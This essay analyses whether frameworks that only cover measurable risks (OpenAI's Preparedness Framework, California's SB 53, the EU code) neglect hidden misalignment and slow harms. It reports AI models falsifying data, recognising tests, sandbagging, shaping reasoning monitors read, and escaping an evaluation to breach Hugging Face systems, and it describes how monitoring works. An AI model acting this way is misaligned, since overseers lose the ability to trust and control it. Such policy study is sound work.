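# Whether requiring measurable risk makes AI safety frameworks neglect hidden and slow harms

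## The claim and how it can be tested

In an AI risk framework, a company or government lists the dangers from AI that it will watch for and commits to certain steps if one of them appears. Some frameworks cover only dangers that someone can measure. This measurability requirement is attractive because nobody can check a promise about something nobody can test. The worry is that it also excludes the dangers that are hardest to see, especially deception by AI systems and harms that build up slowly over months or years.

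Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI could test the danger that the model would be used for hacking, but it mostly could not test a second danger. To test hacking, OpenAI's staff had the model attack software and checked whether the attacks worked. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the testers built a new set from 20 more recent serious flaws. While working on that set, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it took over a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and a successful break-in is strong evidence of danger. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while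 it strengthened its protections.

The other danger was hidden misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend and does not reveal them in tests. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Astra's written reasoning also mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports Apollo's conclusion that the low rates were therefore not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI added that it would probably not reliably detect the model underperforming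 on purpose.

OpenAI treated the two dangers differently. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra could hack at the level it feared. On that basis, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. In September it released the model, although no test could rule out hidden misalignment. It had reasons to do so, since most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came from trials in which testers told it to, and Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did in the company's other tests. OpenAI also added monitoring. Still, being unable to rule out a danger led OpenAI to pause some work in one case but not in the other, and the difference may be partly due to what it could measure.

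### What evaluations and thresholds do

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model could do what Astra can, to decide in advance how it would respond as dangerous abilities arrived. Such frameworks rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, called Critical, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level down, at High.

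Every evaluation measures a proxy for what people care about. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts. The model must complete a chain of steps to get from first access to its target. The ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on one might still fail against a company with a competent security team.

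Thresholds need judgement too, because measurability is a matter of degree even for the dangers that frameworks cover. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a research group that specialises in such assessments, examined whether Anthropic's July models had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It could not be more definite, even with extensive non-public data.

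### Three versions of the claim

The complaint about measurability requirements can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim can be a complaint about entry rules, the criteria for which risks a framework or study covers. OpenAI, for example, made measurability one of five conditions for the dangers it tracks. Under such a rule, a danger without a test is left out even if nobody has judged it unimportant. To show that this has happened, one needs the rule and a serious danger that it excluded.

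The claim can also be a complaint about money. On this version, funders favor problems that come with numbers, so a poorly counted harm gets little funding even if everyone recognizes it. This can be tested by checking whether budgets change when the recorded count changes.

The claim can also be a complaint about how people interpret a lack of reported harm. An official may see few reports of some harm and conclude that there is little of it, when nobody was looking or the reports never arrived. This can happen even without a formal requirement that risks be measurable. It can also happen under a framework that fully covers the danger, if the people applying it take a clean test result as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI was careful on this point with Astra. Six days after the release, it amended the system card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the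 model is reliable across settings.

### Hard to measure and hard to understand

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, published a similar argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well allow deployment without a solution. Dai grants that legibility is a spectrum. Dai concludes that working on legible problems may have little value or even do harm, because solving one removes a reason to delay deployment and so leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible, Dai argues, is almost as good as solving it. Dai adds that researchers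 and funders often overlook the same problems that leaders do, and so neglect them.

Readers disputed the premise that leaders stop for problems they can see. One commenter called it the "halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the scandal in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competitive pressure to push firms into deploying a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. Dai responded by replacing "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". His advice about what to work on still follows after this change. But if the category now means whatever happens to stop a release, it no longer explains why some problems stop releases and others don't. Astra slightly supports both sides, since a very visible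 danger did delay it, but only by weeks.

The other objection was that the post contained no examples. Dai replied that illegible problems are hard to illustrate because most readers will fail to understand the example or will dismiss it, and later added a link to a list of problems Dai had tried to make more legible over the years. The commenter who had asked for examples suggested that legibility may be a fairly good guide to real importance, and that many obscure problems may get little attention for good reason. Nothing in the post rules this out, since that would require knowing how large the obscure problems really are.

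Dai is writing about whether a risk is understood, though, while a measurability requirement is about whether it can be measured, and a risk can meet either condition without the other. Anyone can grasp the idea of an AI system that behaves well only while its makers are watching, yet there is no agreed way to test for it. Meanwhile, OpenAI can put a precise figure on something few politicians would recognise as a danger. It gave Astra instructions about the form of its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and within one band of reasoning lengths the model complied 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol. This matters because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can shape it at will could hide things from them. Further measurement would not make this danger easier to explain.

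The remedies also differ: leaders who don't understand a problem need a better explanation of it, but if nobody can measure the problem, people need a new method or a rule that allows them to act without one. One reader of Dai's post sorted illegible problems into four groups: problems that will affect only future systems, problems that take long chains of reasoning to explain, problems that people miss because they start from a wrong assumption, and problems that are emotionally or politically inconvenient. Only the first group clearly consists of measurement problems, because there is nothing yet to measure.

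### Why disease records offer a test

Nobody can yet say how much AI harm current tests miss. Epidemiologists have sometimes been able to say how much disease their tests missed, so their records are worth examining.

Public health surveillance is the routine collection of reports of disease and death. Clinics and laboratories notify a health department of certain diagnoses, registrars pass on causes of death, and officials add up the reports. A case is counted only if the sick person reaches a clinic, someone there recognises the disease, and someone sends in the report. Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 60% of people with some disease see a clinician, half of those get the right diagnosis, and clinicians report 70% of the cases they diagnose. The system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it records, is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. The other 79% are the undercount, which can't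 be seen in the official total, because a district can report zero cases either when it has no disease or when it has no clinic.

These records are useful because researchers sometimes came back later and counted properly, for example by going from house to house or by testing blood from people who had never felt ill. In those cases, we can compare what the officials had on record, what they did about it, and how big the problem had been all along.

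The comparison with disease has two weaknesses. Researchers tend to go back and count where they already expect to find something, so the sample probably leaves out unmeasured problems that would have turned out to be trivial, which biases the history in favour of the claim. The record of disease could also make the task look easier than it is, because a deceptive model, unlike a virus, might detect that it is being measured.

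### What would count for and against it

Finding that a neglected harm is also poorly counted is not yet evidence that the poor counting caused the neglect. There are at least four other explanations for the neglect, and some of them also explain the poor counting.

A harm may get little attention simply because it is small. A later count can settle this, especially if it includes illness as well as death. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is designed to include both, and one DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Officials may also see little point in counting a harm that has no known remedy. In that case, attention should arrive together with a treatment, whatever the earlier statistics showed.

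Political weakness is harder to separate out. People with little money or influence tend to live far from clinics and die without a death certificate, and they are also the easiest for governments to ignore. Poverty could then cause both the undercount and the neglect, and a better count would change little. Commercial interest can reverse the order of events. A company that profits from a product has reason not to study its harms and to dispute studies by others, so data can be missing because someone wanted to avoid collecting them. Several of Dai's commenters took roughly this view of AI. One thought elites already understand the alignment problem, ignore it for the usual reasons of money and power, and would take an interest as soon as a solution became cheap.

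The best evidence for the claim would therefore be a case in which a harm was large all along, a rule or habit of measurement kept it out of view, and attention followed soon after a good count, while the remedy, the victims and the commercial interests stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger still if a document showed officials giving the lack of data as their reason for doing nothing. Few real cases will meet all these conditions. Evidence against the claim would include a harm that was well measured but still received little funding or attention, one that authorities acted on before anyone could measure it, or one that turned out to be minor once it was investigated.

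Some evidence from AI already counts against the broadest form of the claim. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued at length that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It based this on experience with earlier models, the way it had trained the current ones and its alignment tests. One weakness it listed in the argument was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI assessed the risk of misalignment in the AI agents they use internally. So a framework can include a danger without a reliable measure of its size. It is less clear that such a danger can delay a model's use. OpenAI does require its models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely, but the doubt that Apollo raised about Astra's good behaviour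 also applies to tests of this kind.

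## OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

OpenAI made measurability a formal condition in April 2025, when it published the second version of its framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability that AI models may develop becomes a Tracked Category, which brings the heaviest duties, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to severe harm.
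2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that are closely tied to the danger of that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach a set size under a believable threat model, meaning an account of who or what could cause it and how. That size is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. An old kind of harm still qualifies if frontier AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a new kind of attacker.
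5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or nobody can prevent it after the triggering event because no feasible remedy exists.

The second criterion is more lenient than it sounds. OpenAI doesn't have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and it doesn't need a finished test as long as it could build one. The criterion does require a model ability that increases with the danger. Hacking fits well, because a model that can break into more systems can do more damage.

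Hidden misalignment fits the measurability rule poorly. Better ability tests would not change that, because they measure what a model can do, while misalignment concerns what it tends to do when it has the choice. Two models could get the same score on every ability test even if one had aims its developers never intended.

The fifth criterion is a bigger obstacle for slow harms. If AI companions gradually made millions of people lonelier and yearly surveys recorded the change exactly, the harm would be measurable, and the economic losses might even be large enough to count as severe. It would still fail the fifth criterion, because people would not feel it at once and could recover from it. A slow harm that nobody could reverse might pass. Anyone who wants OpenAI to track slow, reversible harms should therefore object to the fifth criterion, because better data alone would not make those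 harms eligible.

OpenAI said it kept the list short because it believes that only a limited number of AI abilities could create new risks of severe harm. It set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It was also releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". These are sensible reasons for limiting which risks can stop a release, since a company that promises to hold back a dangerous model needs some way to identify one. They are weaker reasons for leaving a danger without any rule at all, so it matters how OpenAI handles the risks that fail the criteria.

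### What OpenAI must do in each category

The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, it runs automated tests in these areas and compares the results with scores it chose in advance as warning signs. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, which can accept them or ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The same process covers AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a big enough advance.

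If a model reaches the High threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

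A danger that OpenAI considers serious but that fails the criteria can become a Research Category. The five Research Categories are sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to working out how each harm could happen, developing better tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the research periodically and may recommend changes. Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so a bad result in one does not by itself block a release.

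OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category, and some of these can impose requirements. For example, if a model has reached High or Critical in any Tracked Category and OpenAI finds that it can act alone over long periods, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also considers misalignment when it designs safeguards for a tracked danger, since it considers both a malicious user and a misaligned model that causes the harm on its own.

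In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman thought this was much better than the previous version, which had a single sentence on alignment, but still found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. Stein-Perlman also noted that hacking was the only category that triggered them. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model rated High for hacking needs protection against misalignment before OpenAI's staff can use it on a large scale, while a model rated High for self-improvement needs only security controls. A model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking would face a weaker rule, unless OpenAI also used the response it lists under long-range autonomy.

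Even where the rule applies, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards work. One argument the framework allows is that the model applies human values in new situations and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. Astra's low rates in Apollo Research's tests were evidence of this kind, but Apollo did not consider them substantial evidence. Covering misalignment as a route to a measurable danger therefore still leaves OpenAI with the measurement problem when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

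### Why each risk failed the criteria

OpenAI wrote that Research Categories either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. It added a short explanation for some of them, but did not publish a table showing which criterion each risk failed.

Sandbagging probably belongs here on both grounds. When a model hides its abilities, the hiding doesn't itself hurt anyone, but it makes every other test less trustworthy. It is also hard to measure because the model is concealing what the testers want to see. OpenAI's listed response is either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper limit for the model's abilities. The second option lets OpenAI act without a measurement, although someone still has to choose how much hidden ability to assume.

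OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which Astra underperformed without being detected. This could not have lowered Astra's hacking rating, because the model had already shown enough hacking ability to reach the top level. Undetected underperformance would matter much more for a model that scored just below a threshold.

Undermining safeguards covers deception, collusion with the AI systems that oversee a model, and planting flaws in the code of its safeguards. OpenAI defines it, like sandbagging, as both an ability and a tendency, and a test of ability can't capture the tendency. If a model is rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category, its safeguards must hold up against whatever ability or tendency of this kind OpenAI has "discovered", so deception that nobody has discovered doesn't trigger this requirement. This part of the framework comes closest to addressing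 the worry that measurement leaves out deceptive AI.

Neither of these risks had its own category in OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), so it would be misleading to say that OpenAI demoted either of them in 2025. The first version put tests of deception under persuasion, beside tests of social engineering, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking mainly about models that fool the public. In 2025, OpenAI gave a name and a research programme to deception aimed at a model's overseers, but tests of deception were no longer part of a category that could stop a release.

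In 2023, OpenAI treated model autonomy as one Tracked Category, which covered a model's ability to act without supervision, survive and copy itself, and do AI research. In 2025, it split this category into three and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list, because it said the threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication were not yet mature enough. That sounds more like a failure to meet the plausible or severe criterion than the measurable one, and OpenAI referred in the same passage to evaluations that applied to both capabilities.

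The demotion greatly changed OpenAI's written rules. In the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, and OpenAI could not develop such a model further without first reducing the risk. The 2025 version has no such rule for autonomous replication. Its listed response is to turn the risk into a Tracked Category, which would mean writing a rule later.

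Nuclear weapons show the effect of the measurability rule more clearly, because OpenAI wrote that their development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Its staff can't check whether a model has supplied a missing step in a weapon design if they aren't allowed to know the step. The obstacle is access more than science, since a government laboratory with the right clearances could run the test, but the criterion is whether OpenAI can build or adopt one. OpenAI also mentioned that fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get, which is a reason to think the danger is small whether or not anyone can measure it. It planned to consult American security officials and to give nuclear risks priority over radiological ones because nuclear risks were likely to be far more severe.

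OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement suggests that it doesn't drop every risk that is hard to measure. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list while describing the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No test measures that effect directly. Under one of the two definitions of Critical, a model must produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would know that a model had met this definition only after months of accelerated research, although it also set an earlier warning sign, the arrival of a superhuman AI research scientist.

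Strictly speaking, this is consistent with the rule, because OpenAI can test how well a model does research, even though the acceleration that might follow is hard to track. But the thresholds are rough, and METR's trouble deciding whether Anthropic's models had crossed a similar one suggests that they may remain so. OpenAI evidently accepts a loose measurement when it takes the danger seriously enough. Whether a risk counts as "measurable" therefore seems to be more a matter of judgement than a fixed test, which leaves OpenAI room to include or exclude a risk.

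### Why persuasion left the framework

Persuasion is the only one of the original risks that OpenAI removed without keeping it as a Research Category. In 2023 OpenAI had given it a four-level scale. A Low model's writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model's writing matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A High model was as effective as a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

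Researchers could test at least the lower half of this scale by showing people arguments from a model and from humans and comparing how far each moved their opinions. So OpenAI probably didn't remove persuasion for lack of a test, and it did not give that as a reason. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and pointed to its definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must hold back a model.

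A definition based on deaths, injuries and dollars does seem to make persuasion less likely to qualify as a tracked risk. If AI-written propaganda swung an election, nobody might die and economists might never agree on the cost. On this reading, the third criterion does impose a measurability requirement, because harm to a democracy can't be measured in the units OpenAI chose.

That explanation is incomplete, because persuasion was a Tracked Category under OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which was almost the same as the new one: hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". OpenAI replaced "many" with "thousands", which hardly seems enough to exclude a weapon for controlling nation-states. It may have decided that such a model was implausible, or that the harm would be too gradual to meet the new fifth criterion, but it did not explain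 which.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected OpenAI's reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that OpenAI must still do its part, and he quotes the old Critical threshold to show how much was at stake. Mowshowitz also asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, about the company's argument. Its output described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category.

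Mowshowitz is more convincing on this point. Laws on labelling AI content might help against a large volume of mediocre propaganda, but they would do little against a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If OpenAI thought such a model was too unlikely to plan for, a Research Category would have let it keep checking with little effort. Fortune (2025) reported that experts in AI safety and security were divided over the new framework as a whole, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

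### Dangers that nobody has named

A more general limit of a framework built from named categories is that a danger has to be on the list before anyone tests for it. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. Staff were to follow new research, watch for misuse of OpenAI's products, and keep considering whether to add a category and how to grade it. OpenAI described the original categories as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

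The 2025 version drops this search as a separate element. OpenAI instead promises a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. It will review the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

The 2023 process had no measurability requirement, so OpenAI could in principle add a danger first and work out how to grade it afterwards. Since 2025, a new danger has had to meet all five criteria before it gets thresholds that can delay a model. But the 2023 version had no intermediate level, so a danger that OpenAI only half understood had to be either listed or left out. OpenAI now lists such dangers publicly as Research Categories, with some work to be done on them. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, both new as categories in 2025, may have come from the earlier search,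 although OpenAI does not say so.

### The 2026 incident and the unfinished rewrite

The framework's most serious known failure so far involved hacking, which was a Tracked Category and probably the one with the best tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, in July 2026 models in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

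Inadequate monitoring was part of the failure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly its staff's use of frontier models and its largest training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

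OpenAI had a category for this danger and a way to measure it, so the problem differs from that of a risk that fails the criteria. OpenAI's estimate for this model was too low, and the company treated the low estimate as a reason not to watch. It warned about this in the framework in 2025, writing that it regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

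OpenAI has since made monitoring depend less on judgements about individual runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. It is paying for this without knowing how often its models misbehave, which shows that it can act on a danger before measuring it well.

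OpenAI also built a new test that gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests that simulated the conditions of the incident, and Astra never did. The test measures a tendency, which is the kind of thing the second criterion leaves out, and OpenAI developed it only after the harm had occurred. Astra's score warrants some caution because that model often recognizes tests.

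Astra's hacking rating also affected the safeguards OpenAI needed against misalignment. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so in any category. The rating required safeguards against both misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself. In addition to its alignment tests for internal use, OpenAI monitored all tool use in the public release. If Astra had been worse at hacking, the framework would have required less protection against its possible misalignment, even though its aims would have been just as uncertain.

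In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told reporters on August 18 that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI also wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but it did not say that it would drop any of the five criteria. There was also confusion about who would do the work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

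By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published the new version. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's early guidelines for structured safety arguments, said on September 28 that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The 2025 criteria, including the requirement that a risk be measurable, therefore appear to remain in place. OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements.

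OpenAI's more recent descriptions of its safety work are organised differently. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, follows the stages of a model's life: containing it during research, testing its alignment and monitoring its behaviour during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. If the rewritten framework follows that plan, it could require protections against a model's misalignment at every stage, whatever the model's hacking score. OpenAI could also keep the five criteria and add these protections, but then deception would still have no threshold of its own.

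## What California's law and the EU code count as a serious AI risk

OpenAI wrote its own five criteria and can change them at any time, but it has since also had to follow definitions set by others. The European Commission published a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models in July 2025, and California enacted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) that September. Both can give a developer duties over a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. California's law still leaves out most slow harms, but for a reason other than measurability.

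### California's single-incident rule

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

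- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under California's law, a risk counts as serious only if the developer can foresee the harm, but the developer doesn't need to have a test for it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it.

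Because of the single-incident wording, the law can treat harms of the same total size very differently. Suppose an AI agent, acting with no human oversight, tricks a bank into one transfer of $1.2 billion. This is theft by false pretence, which the law lists, and the loss is above $1 billion, so the risk of it counts as catastrophic. Now suppose the same agent tricks 400,000 people out of $3,000 each over two years. This is also theft, and the total is also $1.2 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold. The risk falls outside the definition unless a court treats the whole campaign as one incident, which it might, since the law doesn't define "single incident".

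An earlier draft of the law would have made that argument much easier. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and two years of fraud by one agent sounds like a scheme. The final law defines a single event more narrowly, though it requires a lower human toll than the draft's 100 people.

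The exclusion in this example has nothing to do with measurement, since investigators could add up the losses from the victims' bank statements. Many other slow harms would be excluded even under the earlier wording, because the model does none of the three things it lists. A chatbot's bad medical advice might contribute to five deaths a month for a year, or 60 in total, but giving bad advice isn't on the list. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their roles, isn't on it either.

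California's law covers deception better. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to draw it out and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments.

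The office must publish anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents every year from January 2027. As with disease reports, the count could be low because nobody looked hard for incidents.

According to AGORA's copy of the law, California's Department of Technology must also reconsider the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year. The law doesn't require this for the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has no standing duty to ask whether the single-incident rule leaves out too much.

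### How the EU code handles risks without numbers

The EU code is voluntary. Its chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describe it as a tool that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four "systemic risks":

- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
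- CBRN risks are those of enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists deception and misalignment among the possible causes.
- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Developers must always assess these four risks and must also look for other systemic risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, democratic processes and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. The code sets no minimum death toll and doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. When developers analyse a risk, they should consider whether it would arise quickly and whether it would be hard to reverse,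 but a risk can qualify without either feature. OpenAI's fifth criterion, by contrast, requires one or the other.

Another requirement could still exclude slow harms. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that much weaker chatbots can also make people lonely or write scam messages, so these risks are not specific to the capabilities of its newest model.

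The code sets out how a developer can assess an identified risk without good numbers. The developer first writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents, expert interviews, forecasts or surveys of the people affected. It tests the model, including with open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a percentage and a sum in euros, but it can also be a word such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Developers who sign the code also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

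The measurability requirement applies at the next step, when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the named four. A company may therefore judge a danger to public mental health by a looser standard, but it needs measurable tiers for loss of control and manipulation, which are probably the two hardest of the four to measure.

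Under OpenAI's own rule, a danger can't join the tracked list unless there is a test for it. The EU code also requires measurability, but a developer without a measurable tier for loss of control must still address that risk, as well as define a tier for it. If the developer can't show that the risk is acceptable, it may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

The European Commission's code requires risk tiers to refer to a model's abilities but makes tendencies optional, so a developer can satisfy this part of the code by measuring how well a model could deceive people without learning whether it does. The code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms, and testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this. However, Apollo Research's difficulty in interpreting Astra's good behaviour suggests that a developer could use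 the best available techniques and still not know whether a model is deceptive.

The duty to monitor models after release may be the more useful part of the code for slow harms. Developers must gather information about a model's effects, for instance from user feedback, incident forms and outside researchers. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on July 17, 2026, the Commission's AI Office discussed this with companies that had signed the code. The office suggested that evidence from real-world use could complement tests done before release.

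### OpenAI under its own rules and under the law

OpenAI now has two frameworks that can be compared, one it wrote for its own purposes and one it wrote for regulators. OpenAI (2026) announced the second on May 28 and said it applies relevant parts of the company's approach to specific regulatory obligations. The company called the first, the Preparedness Framework, "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. That framework requires a tracked risk to be measurable.

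OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four risks that the EU code names. It also adopts California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm. These figures are far below those in OpenAI's own definition, which are thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two frameworks differ most on the dangers that are hardest to measure.

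| Danger | Framework OpenAI wrote for itself (2025) | Framework OpenAI wrote for regulators (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Covered, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Covered, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category, no thresholds | Covered under CBRN, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
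| Deception of overseers | Research Category, no thresholds | Covered under loss of control, with three exploratory tiers |
| Manipulation of the public | Removed | Covered, with no published tiers |

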